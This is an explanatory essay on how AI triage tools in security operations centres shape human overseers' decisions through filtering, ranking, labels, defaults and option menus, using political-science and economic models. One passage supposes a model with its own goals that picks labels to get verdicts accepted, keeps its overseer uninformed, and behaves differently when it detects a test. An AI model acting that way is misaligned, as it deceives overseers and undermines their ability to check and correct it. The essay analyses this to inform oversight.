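# How alert filtering and ranking in AI security tools shape what human overseers decide

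## How a security alert reaches a person, and where a tool shapes the choice

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for signs of attack and investigates them. It spends much of its day on alerts, which are notices from detection software that some recorded activity may be an attack. Most alerts have a harmless cause. Because there are usually far more alerts than the staff can read, software processes them first. It drops some, sorts the rest, attaches a judgment such as "malicious" or "benign", and increasingly proposes a response. The overseer is the person formally responsible for the decision, either an analyst or that analyst's manager. The overseer still decides, but only about the alerts the software passes on, and sees them as the software has sorted and labelled them.

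### One login, from log entry to response

Suppose someone enters an accountant's password at 03:12 from a country where the accountant has never worked. Either the accountant is travelling or someone has stolen the password.

The server that accepts the password writes a log entry with the account, time, network address and result. The entry looks much like the thousands around it. Before the SOC can notice it, a copy has to reach the SIEM (security information and event management platform), which collects and searches logs from across the network. This step can fail. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes an organisation that forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that check passwords and permissions. The SIEM misses anything that happens on the other two.

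If the entry arrives, the SIEM compares it with detection rules and with a baseline of normal activity. One rule might raise an alert when an account logs in from a country it has not used in the past 90 days. The accountant's login matches, so the rule produces an alert. A filter, which is a rule or model that decides which events or alerts reach a person, may still block it. A company with a large travelling sales force might well have a filter that drops new-country alerts whenever the password was right. Other software may merge the alert with related ones into a single incident.

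An alert that isn't filtered out joins a queue, usually with a score that sets its position. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, describes how analysts usually divide the work. Tier 1 analysts do triage, which is the first decision on whether to close an alert or investigate it further. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that tier 1 passes up, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and search for attackers that no alert has revealed. In this example, the tier 1 analyst might check the accountant's calendar, earlier logins, and what the account did after 03:12.

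The response comes next, and could be a phone call to the accountant, a forced password change or a block on the account. A SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) can carry out some of these steps itself by following a prewritten playbook. Hubbard (2026), an instructor at the security training organisation SANS Institute, summarises the path in five verbs (collect, detect, triage, investigate, respond) and argues that AI is changing all of them.

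### More alerts than readers

*11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, treats overload as normal because most organisations generate more data than a security operations centre (SOC) can process. A SOC can collect less data to avoid overwhelming its analysts, but it then risks losing evidence.

Survey figures on alerts are consistent with this, though they mostly come from vendors. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute study, commissioned by the vendor Crogl, in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day, seven people to handle them, and investigated 37%. Techzine reported that a survey of 1,450 professionals by another vendor, Vectra AI, found 63% of alerts unaddressed, even though daily volume had fallen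 from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), also a sponsored paper, calculates that 4,500 alerts at ten minutes each take 750 hours, which is nearly 94 people working eight hours without a break.

Better evidence comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues' *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, which analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center's SOC has nine members, and there were 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. From 2020 a router blocked some of the sources automatically, so the team did not handle every alert by hand. When the researchers matched the alerts against forensic reports of successful attacks, they found that about 0.01% of alerts were connected to a successful attack. This is a single research facility with an unusually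 open network, and other SOCs will have different numbers.

Of the remaining alerts, at least 27% were attack attempts, in which a real attacker tried and failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate explanation, as with the travelling accountant. A false positive in the strict sense is an error, such as an address database placing a domestic login in the wrong country. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, reports a similar finding from 21 practitioners, who attributed most of their supposed false positives to benign triggers. Telling a harmless alert from a dangerous one therefore often takes knowledge of the organisation, such as who is travelling this week. Software that filters alerts may not find that knowledge in the logs.

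In a simple example, a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, 10 of which come from real attacks, and its analysts can read 100. The example assumes that each of the 10 comes from a different attack, though in practice one attack can set off many alerts. In one break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, a single compromised server produced 1,069 alerts of one type.

If the analysts picked their 100 alerts at random, they would find an average of one real attack a day, and none on about one day in three. Reading alerts in order of arrival would favour whatever happens just after the shift begins. A person or a tool therefore has to choose which 100 the analysts read.

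### Measuring the choice

Recall and precision measure how good the choice is. Recall is the share of real attacks that the tool flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks. A false negative is a real attack that the tool classifies as harmless or raises no alert for. In the table's hypothetical case, the tool flags exactly the 100 alerts the analysts can read and treats the other 900 as harmless.

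| How the 100 alerts are chosen | Real attacks among them | Recall | Precision | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average day) | 1 | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| By a fairly good tool | 8 | 80% | 8% | 2 |
| By a perfect tool | 10 | 100% | 10% | 0 |

Even with a perfect tool, 90 of the 100 alerts the analysts review in a day would be harmless, because only 10 of the 1,000 alerts are real. Accuracy is a nearly useless measure here, because a tool that closed all 1,000 alerts as benign would be right 99% of the time and miss every attack.

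The cause is the base rate, the share of all alerts that come from real attacks, which is 1% in the example. Ndichu and colleagues credit the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson with formalising this problem for intrusion detection. On an average day, a tool that judges 95% of attacks and 95% of harmless alerts correctly would flag 9.5 of the 10 attacks and 49.5 of the 990 harmless alerts, so about five in six of its warnings would be wrong. Yang and colleagues measured a much lower base rate, 0.01%. At that rate, the same tool would be right about once in 500 warnings, and a queue of 1,000 alerts a day would contain one alert from a real attack every ten days.

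Recall also depends on which attacks are included in the total. A recall of 80% normally means 80% of the attacks that produced an alert. Network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period that Yang and colleagues studied. Even a perfect ranking of those alerts would have missed these 4 attacks, and nothing in the queue would have shown that they were missing.

### A tool can do a great deal without acting

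*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each stage. For the accountant's login, gathering means pulling in the log entry and the account's history. Analysis covers the rule match and the score. Selecting a decision produces something like "probable stolen password, recommend disabling the account", and acting means disabling it.

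A tool can therefore be highly automated in gathering, analysis and selection while doing nothing in the acting stage. The account stays as it was until a person clicks. Such a tool is advisory in the acting stage, but Parasuraman and colleagues caution that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who used to search logs and now works down a ranked list has a different job, even if the tool has never blocked anyone.

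Dropped alerts are hard to place in the scheme. Dropping an alert resembles analysis because it changes nothing on the network, but it can have the same effect as a decision. If the alert was about a login with a stolen password, the thief keeps the account, just as if an overseer had examined the login and decided to leave it alone.

Language models have mostly expanded the analysis and selection stages. Ndichu and colleagues describe models that explain why a filter suppressed an alert, add context to a ranking, turn a group of alerts into a narrative of an attack, and draft reports and response playbooks. Agents, which are language models that can operate other software, can investigate an alert by querying the SIEM, looking up the history of the user and the machine, opening suspicious files in an isolated environment, comparing the results with intelligence on known attackers, and writing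 up a finding. Before opening any logs, an analyst might then read a paragraph attributing the accountant's login to a business trip.

Field evidence for these abilities is limited. The survey's main field study covered 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation made to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% of the queries concerned understanding or writing commands, and 22% concerned writing or editing text. The analysts mostly used the model to make sense of what they were looking at, and made the high-stakes decisions themselves. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the analysts chose what to ask it, so these figures are a poor guide to an agent that works through every alert before a person sees it. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work, but the studies they reviewed do not settle what the newest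 models could do.

In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which had 444 respondents, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

### Five points of influence

Along the path of the login there are five places where a tool's settings can change what the overseer ends up deciding.

1. What becomes an alert. Log collection, detection rules and filters settle whether the 03:12 login ever exists as something to look at.
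2. Its rank. In a SOC that reads 100 alerts a day, place 90 gets a reader and place 110 does not.
3. Its label. The tool may attach a verdict, its stated judgment on the alert, and a description. "Likely business travel" and "login from new country, no travel on record" invite different amounts of checking, the more so given automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it.
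4. The default, or what happens if the overseer does nothing. An unread alert might close itself after 24 hours, or it might go up to tier 2.
5. The proposed responses. If the option set, the responses that the tool puts before the overseer, consists of "close" and "disable account", a phone call to the accountant may not occur to anyone at four in the morning.

### Agenda-setting power

Whoever controls any of these points has agenda-setting power, meaning they can influence the outcome by deciding what is considered, in what order and among which options. That may be the vendor that trained the scoring model, or an engineer who set a threshold two years ago and has since left.

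The idea comes from the study of politics. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that every political organisation lets some conflicts in and keeps others out, and that whoever defines the alternatives holds the greatest power. At the time, sociologists studying who ran American towns kept finding a small elite, while political scientists, who looked at who prevailed in actual decisions, kept finding that power was widely spread. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) replied that a study of decisions cannot detect power that keeps an issue from coming up for decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called this "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues.

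This closely parallels a SOC. An audit of the 100 alerts that analysts read would show people weighing evidence and sometimes overruling the tool, but it would leave out the other 900 alerts.

The parallel has limits. In their 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz reserve "power" for cases where two parties' interests or values conflict and one gives way for fear of a sanction. An alert filter involves no threat of a sanction, so by their definitions it would have influence at most. Their observation that much can be settled before the visible decision still applies, and later formal models of agenda control reach the same result without assuming threats.

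Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, made the more damaging complaint that the concept had never become a usable analytic tool and didn't separate covert control from the bias that any set of procedures has. The complaint about usability is weaker in a SOC than in a town, because a filter can keep a list of everything it dropped and a person can read a sample, while nobody can list the grievances that citizens never voiced. Debnam's distinction is still useful, because the same login could be missed whether a manager quietly raised the threshold to hide a backlog or the threshold came with the product, and the two cases call for different remedies.

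Analysts can also start an investigation without an alert. In threat hunting, they search the logs to follow up their own suspicions, and MITRE rates this among the best ways to find attackers who slip past routine detection. But hunters can search only the logs that someone chose to collect, so they will also miss the accountant's login if it went through one of the two unconnected servers.

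## Why a tool that only advises can decide outcomes

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which AI is a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a component, while people supply the goals. Earlier writers on very capable AI had often imagined a single agent pursuing its own aims in the world. Drexler's picture rests on something close to the intuitive idea that people stay in charge of a tool as long as they set its goals and take the actions themselves. A triage tool fits this picture well, since it scores and labels alerts and someone else decides what to do about them.

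Drexler accepts that people will hand over some decisions completely because they must be made so fast, such as launching defensive missiles or making high-frequency trades. Drexler expects people to keep control of slower, more important decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly, by gut feeling if necessary.

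Whether an overseer who picks from a list is in control depends partly on how developers score the advice. Suppose a tool recommends disabling the accountant's account after the 03:12 login. If developers reward the tool for what happens afterwards, the reward depends on whether the overseer accepts, so training favours wording that exaggerates the danger. Drexler's alternative is to reward the tool for the result expected if the overseer accepts. That result is the same whether the overseer has a 20% or a 90% chance of agreeing, so exaggeration doesn't increase the reward.

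This fixes the wording of a single recommendation, but not which recommendations make the list. Suppose disabling the account would stop a thief ten hours sooner than doing nothing, while phoning the accountant first would stop the thief eight hours sooner and wouldn't lock out an innocent traveller. An overseer who sees both options, with honest estimates, picks the phone call. But if developers score the list by hours saved, leaving out the phone call raises the score from eight to ten, because the overseer then disables the account. Drexler suggests judging a set of options by Pareto criteria, under which an option stays on the list unless another is at least as good on every count and better on one. This keeps the phone call on the list only if someone has included inconvenience to travellers among the criteria.

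### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models how much control over the options affects the outcome of local referendums on public spending. A school board or similar body, the "setter", proposes a budget. Voters can only approve or reject it, and if they reject it, a fall-back budget applies, usually fixed by law. The setter wants the largest budget voters will pass, knows their preferences and faces no rival proposal.

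A SOC's possible responses to an attack can go on a containment scale from 0 (leave everything running) to 10 (disconnect the whole office). The overseer prefers 5, which might mean disabling one account and isolating one laptop, and likes responses less the further they are from 5 in either direction. If the overseer does nothing, existing automatic rules provide containment of 1. The tool proposes a single response, and its developers have tuned it to get as much containment as possible.

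Doing nothing and a response of 9 are both four steps from the overseer's ideal of 5. The overseer will therefore accept anything up to 9 (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes), so the tool's best proposal is 9. The overseer is free to refuse but agrees to a result that, by the overseer's own standards, is no better than doing nothing. If amending the proposal takes no effort, the overseer will change the 9 to a 5, and control over the proposal gives the tool no advantage.

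| Containment if the overseer does nothing | Highest proposal the overseer accepts | Steps beyond the overseer's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

The setter can get more when the fall-back is worse. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them, because the setter can then no longer threaten them with having no service. In the SOC, a modest automatic response that raised the fall-back from 1 to 3 would lower the tool's best proposal from 9 to 7. The fall-back can also be very old. In Oregon, a school district's fall-back budget was based on its 1916 spending, raised by 6% a year, so that spending still affected how much a school board could extract in the 1970s. A default that an engineer chose years ago can have a similar effect.

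An agenda setter can shape the outcome without being devious. Romer and Rosenthal describe the typical setter as a professional with a stake in the decision, such as a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that the community needs the service.

The model's assumptions are strong, though. Rosenthal (2012) writes in *The Setter Model* that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. A real tool has no exact record of the overseer's ideal outcome, and the overseer will reject proposals that are too drastic. Real decisions also tend to come in series. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes one proposal after another, adapting each to whatever the earlier votes left in place. The setter gets their favourite outcome whatever the initial default, even when voters look ahead. But this is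 a result about legislatures, where different proposals can win different majorities. A lone overseer with stable preferences can reject every proposal, so they can't end up with anything worse than doing nothing, and the limit stays at 9. The result is more worrying for responses that need agreement from security, IT and the department whose computers would go offline.

### A truthful label that doubles the escalations

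In the setter model, everyone knows the facts and the setter controls the options. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies the reverse case, in which the options are open and one party controls the information. It shows that a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate of a perfectly rational judge just by choosing what to investigate, even when the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome. The same arithmetic applies to a SOC.

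In this example, 100 alerts have survived earlier filtering and 30 of them come from real attacks, a much higher proportion than the 10 in 1,000 of the running example. The overseer knows the proportion but cannot tell which alerts come from attacks, and escalates an alert if the chance of an attack is at least 50%. A vendor that earns money on every escalation designs the label.

Without labels, every alert has a 30% chance of being an attack, and the overseer escalates none. If the labels reveal the truth about each alert, the overseer escalates only the 30 attacks. The vendor does best by marking all 30 attacks and 30 of the 70 harmless alerts "suspicious", and the other 40 "benign". An alert marked "suspicious" then has a 50% chance of being an attack, which just meets the overseer's threshold, so the overseer escalates all 60.

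| Label | Alerts escalated | Attacks among them | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Full truth | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| "Suspicious" or "benign" | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The coarse label is accurate if "suspicious" means a 50% chance of attack, as the vendor says it does. The overseer also reasons correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow stress that the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet still convicts 60%. As the last column shows, the overseer gets 70 decisions right with or without the label, so only the vendor gains from the information.

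No label can achieve more than sixty here, because a rational reader's beliefs have to average out to the true rate. In general, the maximum is the number of real attacks divided by the threshold. The 50% threshold treats a wasted escalation and a missed attack as equally bad, and most security teams would presumably set it far lower. In the running example, if analysts investigated every alert they thought had at least a 10% chance of being an attack, a label could get them to investigate 100 of the 1,000 alerts, although only 10 are real.

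In security, a label that gets people to close alerts is more dangerous. Suppose 60 of the 100 alerts are attacks, so an overseer without labels would escalate everything. Suppose also that the vendor sells its product on keeping the alert queue short. The vendor could mark 21 of the attacks "confirmed" and everything else "low priority". That second group contains 39 attacks and 40 harmless alerts, just under the 50% threshold, so a rational overseer closes all 79. Here too, the overseer would know the proportions and have no reason to object to any particular decision.

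The model assumes that the labelling rule is fixed in advance and that the overseer knows it. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit this is a strong assumption, but argue that it roughly holds in some real settings, such as a rating agency that commits to a procedure for scoring hospitals. They also prove that, if the receiver is rational, a sender who cannot commit to a rule can never gain more than one who can. Software seems well suited to commitment because it applies the same coded rule to every alert, but the overseer has often never seen that rule, and a vendor can change it with an update. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* later modelled partial commitment. In one of its examples, a central bank sometimes issues its official report and sometimes issues whatever message the country's leader prefers, and the firm that reads it cannot tell which it has received. A sensible reader then has to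 discount every report, including the honest ones.

An overseer who is wrong about the rule has no such protection. If the overseer believes that "suspicious" means an 80% chance of attack, the vendor can label all 100 alerts suspicious and get 100 escalations, at least until somebody checks the results. The limit of 60 escalations therefore holds only if the overseer is rational and knows the rule.

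### Why overseers approve what they have not checked

In both models, the overseer has time to consider each case. In a SOC, the more basic problem is that the overseer sees a conclusion and has no time to examine the evidence behind it. The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958), where one part of an organisation draws inferences from evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. The recipients can then hardly judge whether the inferences are right and mostly have to trust whoever made them, which gives that part of the organisation influence.

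The accountant's login goes through this several times. A location database turns the network address into a country, a rule turns the country into "unusual", a model turns "unusual" and other signals into a score of 62, and a language model turns the score and the accountant's history into "likely business travel". The country match may have been only fairly certain, but the analyst can't tell that from the final phrase.

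March and Simon explain how influence moves to whoever summarises. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why a sensible superior would allow this. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each spend effort learning about possible projects. A superior who learns about them picks the best one and ignores the subordinate. A superior who learns nothing approves whatever the subordinate suggests, because picking at random would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

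An invented example shows how strong the incentive to approve the tool's proposals can be. The overseer's preferred response to an alert is worth 1, and not responding is worth 0. The tool finds its own top-scoring response 95% of the time, and that response is worth 0.8 to the overseer on average. The overseer has time to investigate 10% of alerts properly. An overseer who approves the tool's proposals for the rest gets 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8), or about 0.78 per alert. One who approves nothing unchecked gets 0.1. Approving is clearly the better policy, and under it the tool's proposals decide the response to about 86% of alerts.

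By the same formula, a better tool gives the overseer less reason to check it. Without the tool, investigating one more alert is worth 1 to the overseer. With it, the overseer would have got 0.76 on average anyway (0.95 × 0.8), so the extra investigation is worth only 0.24. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior therefore investigates more when the stakes are high and less when the subordinate works hard or shares the superior's interests. Two of the conditions they list as giving subordinates more real authority, overload and urgency, are routine in a SOC.

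Approving proposals without checking them is rational only if even a bad proposal is better than doing nothing. Some responses to an alert would do serious harm, such as taking a hospital's network offline because of a false alarm. Aghion and Tirole note that when some options are harmful, even an uninformed superior can use formal authority to demand verifiable evidence that rules them out. This takes less effort than investigating everything, but it works only if the tool can supply evidence that the overseer can check.

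Aghion and Tirole argue that the superior's loss of control also has benefits. Delegation saves the superior effort, and it encourages initiative, by which they mean the subordinate's effort to find good projects, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look. Delegating to software also saves effort. The argument about initiative applies less well to software, since overruling a trained model doesn't make it search less. It does apply to the people around the tool, such as the engineers who write detection rules and might stop proposing new ones if a manager kept overriding them.

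Their advice on what to delegate seems sound for a SOC as well. A superior should delegate decisions that matter little to the superior or on which the two have similar interests, and keep those the superior already knows a lot about. By that standard, a SOC should delegate closing the hundredth duplicate alert from the company's own vulnerability scanner, but probably not shutting down the payroll server the night before payday. They also describe a middle option, in which the subordinate acts without approval and the superior can reverse the action with some trouble. The superior then steps in only when the mistake is worse than the trouble of undoing it, so small mistakes stand.

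### Where the steering comes from

Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's setter or Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, software in the same position may not want anything, but its output can still push decisions in a consistent direction. For example, a tool might label suspicious logins "likely business travel" too often. This error could have at least three sources.

A tool's advice can reflect its designer's aims. A vendor may find that customers renew their contracts when the alert queue is short, and so raise the threshold for a warning. The model then serves the vendor's aims, and that one choice can affect a great many decisions. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Before such programs, nobody could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts.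 The head of the company behind COMPAS can do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

Another source is an objective that fits the job badly. Lazar points out that engineers have to optimise something measurable, which may be a poor proxy for what matters, and that social media feeds tuned for user engagement spread radicalising misinformation. In a SOC, developers might train the tool to predict which alerts analysts closed in the past. If tired analysts closed travel alerts without reading them, the tool will learn to label such alerts harmless, even though neither the vendor nor the analysts wanted this. Developers might instead test different wordings and keep those that analysts accept most often. After enough rounds, this could produce something like the coarse label in the persuasion model, even if nobody planned to persuade.

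The remaining possibility is that the model has goals of its own. For example, training might have produced a model that chooses its labels to get its verdicts accepted. Only this explanation requires an agent, meaning a system that selects outputs to achieve a goal. Such an agent would also have a reason to keep the overseer uninformed. In Aghion and Tirole's economic model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the superior's does better by withholding information that would make checking easier.

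The label on the accountant's login would be the same in each case, so no one can tell its source by reading it. Anyone judging the tool still needs to know the source, because different sources call for different tests. A badly fitting objective should show up when testers run the tool on old alerts whose true causes they know. A designer's aims may be easier to find in the contract or the sales material. A model with its own goals might give different labels when it detects a test, in which case good results on old alerts would be weaker evidence than they seem.

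Lazar draws the line between tool and power-holder differently, holding that an automated system itself exercises power if it can substantially affect people, could do otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. Such control may be missing, for example, because the system's behaviour comes from its own learning and it operates too fast and too widely for its makers to steer. The system need not be conscious or morally responsible. A tool with a badly fitting objective might therefore qualify if nobody can predict or correct its labels in time, even though it has no goals in the ordinary sense. On either account, the practical question for a SOC is whether anyone can still correct the tool.

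### Authority over the options

The economic models show that an adviser can change an outcome, but whether that amounts to authority over the overseer is a philosophical question. Lazar calls automated systems "Automatic Authorities" when people use them to exercise power over others by largely determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. On this view, power can work through someone's interests, options or beliefs. Lazar's definition of power, unlike Bachrach and Baratz's, doesn't require a threatened sanction, so a filter that determines what an analyst can know, or a menu that determines what they can do, may count.

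Lazar's example of control over options is COVID-19 contact-tracing software for smartphones. Health authorities could decide whether to release an app, but it would only work properly on most phones if it used a Bluetooth protocol from Apple and Google. The companies had designed the protocol to protect privacy in a way that prevented its data from being combined with manual contact tracing. They had thereby decided how to weigh privacy against public health, and Lazar argues that health authorities should have made that decision, whether or not the companies got the balance right. A SOC manager who can choose any response the product supports is in a similar position to the health authorities.

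*Lecture I* (Lazar, 2024) contrasts rules that people can break with software that makes breaking them impossible. An ordinary rule would forbid groping and punish offenders, but Meta's virtual world Horizons puts a boundary around each user's avatar so that nobody can grope it. A response menu without a "phone the user" button works similarly, since nobody had to forbid the call and nobody has to defend leaving it out.

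However, the lecture supports the argument about SOCs only indirectly. It is mainly about "algorithmic intermediaries", the systems through which people communicate and deal with each other. Lazar explicitly excludes software that only supplies analysis to a human decision-maker, such as a risk score for a judge deciding on bail, and most triage tools are software of this kind. *Automatic Authorities* does cover decision support, but mainly as power that the decision-maker holds over the people affected. In the SOC, that is the analyst's power over the accountant, who may find their account locked in the morning.

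Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes a situation closer to the overseer's. Ji argues that a system often exercises authority before the final decision, when it turns merit into a score or need into a predicted cost and so determines which options look realistic or responsible. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, where a person knowingly makes a momentous choice, and drifting, where a person ends up somewhere through inertia and circumstance. Rankings and a lack of visible alternatives can produce drift that looks like a voluntary choice from outside.

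Ji's idea of drift seems to fit a SOC that has accepted the tool's proposals one at a time for a year and now has a security policy nobody chose. But Ji writes about careers and other life-changing decisions, which are far more consequential than closing an alert, and argues from concepts rather than data.

One objection is that this view counts all influence as power. A colleague who summarises a file also shapes what the reader believes, and Lazar concedes that a search engine has no neutral way to order its results. Lazar responds by asking how much power there is and whether it is justified. The amount depends on how large the effects are, how wide a range of choices they cover and how concentrated the power is. Whether it is justified depends on what the power is for, how its holders exercise it and who they are. A vendor whose model ranks alerts for thousands of companies has far more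 power than the colleague, and even if its purposes are good, it could be the wrong holder of that power and exercise it badly.

### Looking elsewhere, learning the bias, adding a second tool

The people who run a SOC can reasonably reply that an overseer can ignore the tool and look at the logs, learn how the tool errs and correct for it, or get a second opinion from another tool. Each of these works under some conditions.

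Looking elsewhere corresponds to free amendment in the setter model, where it brought the result back from 9 to the overseer's ideal of 5. But amending takes time and effort. Suppose the overseer finds working out a different response as bad as an outcome two steps from the ideal. The overseer will then accept anything up to 7, so the tool does best by proposing 7. If working out a different response is as bad as an outcome four steps away, the right to amend changes nothing and the result is 9 again. The protection therefore depends on how easy it is to find and carry out an alternative, and whether analysts actually amend proposals is an empirical question. It also depends on whether the decision is fast or slow, a distinction Drexler makes. A manager who reviews the detection rules every quarter has time to look elsewhere, while an analyst with 60 alerts left in the shift mostly doesn't.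 Overseers also need a reason to look elsewhere, which they don't get from an alert that never appeared.

An analyst who knows the tool's bias can correct for it if the bias is a simple shift. If the tool's probabilities are always 20 points too high, the analyst can subtract 20. Knowing the bias helps much less when the tool gives only a coarse label. The overseer in the persuasion model knows the labelling rule perfectly but still escalates 60 alerts, because 30 attacks and 30 harmless alerts share the same label and knowing the rule doesn't show which are which. That knowledge can still give the overseer grounds to demand a finer label or buy a different product.

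Learning also needs feedback, and the tool's verdicts cut off much of it. In the running example, a fairly good tool leaves 2 of the day's 10 attacks among the 900 alerts that nobody reads. If a reviewer checked 20 of those 900 at random every day and recognised every attack in the sample, they would find one about every three weeks. If the vendor updated its model monthly, the reviewer would see one or two of each version's misses before it was replaced.

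Adding a second tool is the remedy with the best theoretical support. Romer and Rosenthal attribute the setter's power to the lack of competing proposals. When rivals can compete freely for approval, the result moves back to what the median voter wants, which in a SOC means what the overseer wants. If one tool proposes 9 and another proposes 3, an overseer who prefers 5 takes the 3, and the makers of the first tool have to propose something closer to 5 to win the next decision. This works only if each maker gains when the overseer picks its proposal. If both tools maximise containment and their makers have no stake in which one the overseer follows, both would propose 9.

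A second tool's labels help only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the second tool also marks all 30 attacks and 30 of the 70 harmless alerts "suspicious", but its errors are independent of the first tool's. Both tools will then mark only about 13 of the same harmless alerts. The overseer can safely close every alert that lacks both labels and escalate 43 alerts instead of 60, each with a 70% chance of being an attack. If the second tool's errors fall on the same 30 harmless alerts as the first's, perhaps because both makers used the same training data, the second label adds nothing.

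Drexler is optimistic about using AI systems to check each other, and argues that deceptive collusion between them would require peculiar and fragile conditions. But systems with shared training data can make the same errors without colluding. Drexler also warns that if developers succeed by getting people to want their systems' advice, competition will favour the most appealing advice, which may be wrong, just as the most attention-grabbing news is often false. Competition serves Romer and Rosenthal's voters well because they know what they want and can recognise it. An overseer choosing between two accounts of the 03:12 login, one tidy and reassuring and the other full of unanswered questions, may be unable to tell which is right.

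## Choosing which events become alerts

A second tool can correct the first tool's description of the 03:12 login only if the login has become an alert. That depends on which logs the SIEM collects, which detection rules run on them, how high an alert must score before an analyst sees it, and which alerts the software closes without human review.

### Logs, rules and fixed queries

A login on one of the two unconnected directory servers can't trigger any rule. If that server also overwrites its records after a month, nobody can look up the login after that.

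Detection rules then determine which events trigger alerts. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, ships more than 1,700 prebuilt rules, and each customer chooses which to run. Disabling a rule removes a whole kind of event from view, and the reason may have little to do with how dangerous the event is. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports a survey of 250 IT and security professionals in which 40% said their organisations had disabled detection rules, or considered it, because they lacked people to investigate the alerts. The figure comes from Prophet Security, which sells AI that investigates alerts. Disabling a rule leaves less trace than filtering does, because a disabled rule produces no alerts to list.

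Some software closes alerts with a fixed query, and Elastic describes one from its own SOC. For many alerts about cloud services and unusual user behaviour, the software searches other logs for the alert's network address. If one of the company's managed computers was using the same address, the software closes the alert as a false positive. This would correctly close the 03:12 alert if the accountant was abroad with a company laptop, but it would also close the alert if a thief had infected that laptop and was working through it. Elastic runs such queries before any AI agent processes an alert because, it says, most false-positive patterns in a mature SOC are well understood and a query costs less than a language model.

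### What a threshold says about the cost of a missed attack

Suppose a model scores each of the day's 1,000 alerts and passes on those above a threshold. An engineer is choosing between two settings.

| Setting | Alerts passed | Real attacks among them | Recall | Precision | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98 | 8 | 80% | 8% | 8 hours |
| Loose | 299 | 9 | 90% | 3% | 25 hours |

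The analysts can read 100 alerts, so the strict setting fits and the engineer will probably choose it. But that choice also means not reading another 201 alerts a day, which would take about 17 hours and find one more attack.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a missed attack would cost. If an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, reading each alert costs $5 and finding the extra attack costs about $1,000. Keeping the strict setting makes sense only if a missed attack would cost the company less than that, or if the company has a better use for the money. The strict setting could be right for a clumsy attempt on a test server, but probably not for a stolen payroll password.

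More generally, an alert is worth reading if the chance that it is an attack, multiplied by the loss that reading it would prevent, exceeds the cost of reading it. If reading an alert costs $5 and missing an attack costs $10,000, any alert with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being an attack is worth reading. Even the 701 alerts below the loose threshold pass this test on average, because one of them is an attack. The company should then read all 1,000, which would take about ten analysts. This calculation overstates the benefit of reading, since it assumes that analysts recognise every attack they see and stay alert through hundreds of harmless cases. Still, the answer depends heavily on an estimate of loss that the settings page does not include.

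Setting the threshold is therefore a value judgment, although it looks like a technical choice. An engineer can use statistics to work out that the next 201 alerts contain one attack, but not to decide whether catching it is worth two additional salaries, or whether the company may put the risk of missing it on the customers whose data a thief would take. An engineer who adjusts the threshold until analysts can clear the queue in a shift is making a budget decision, possibly without noticing.

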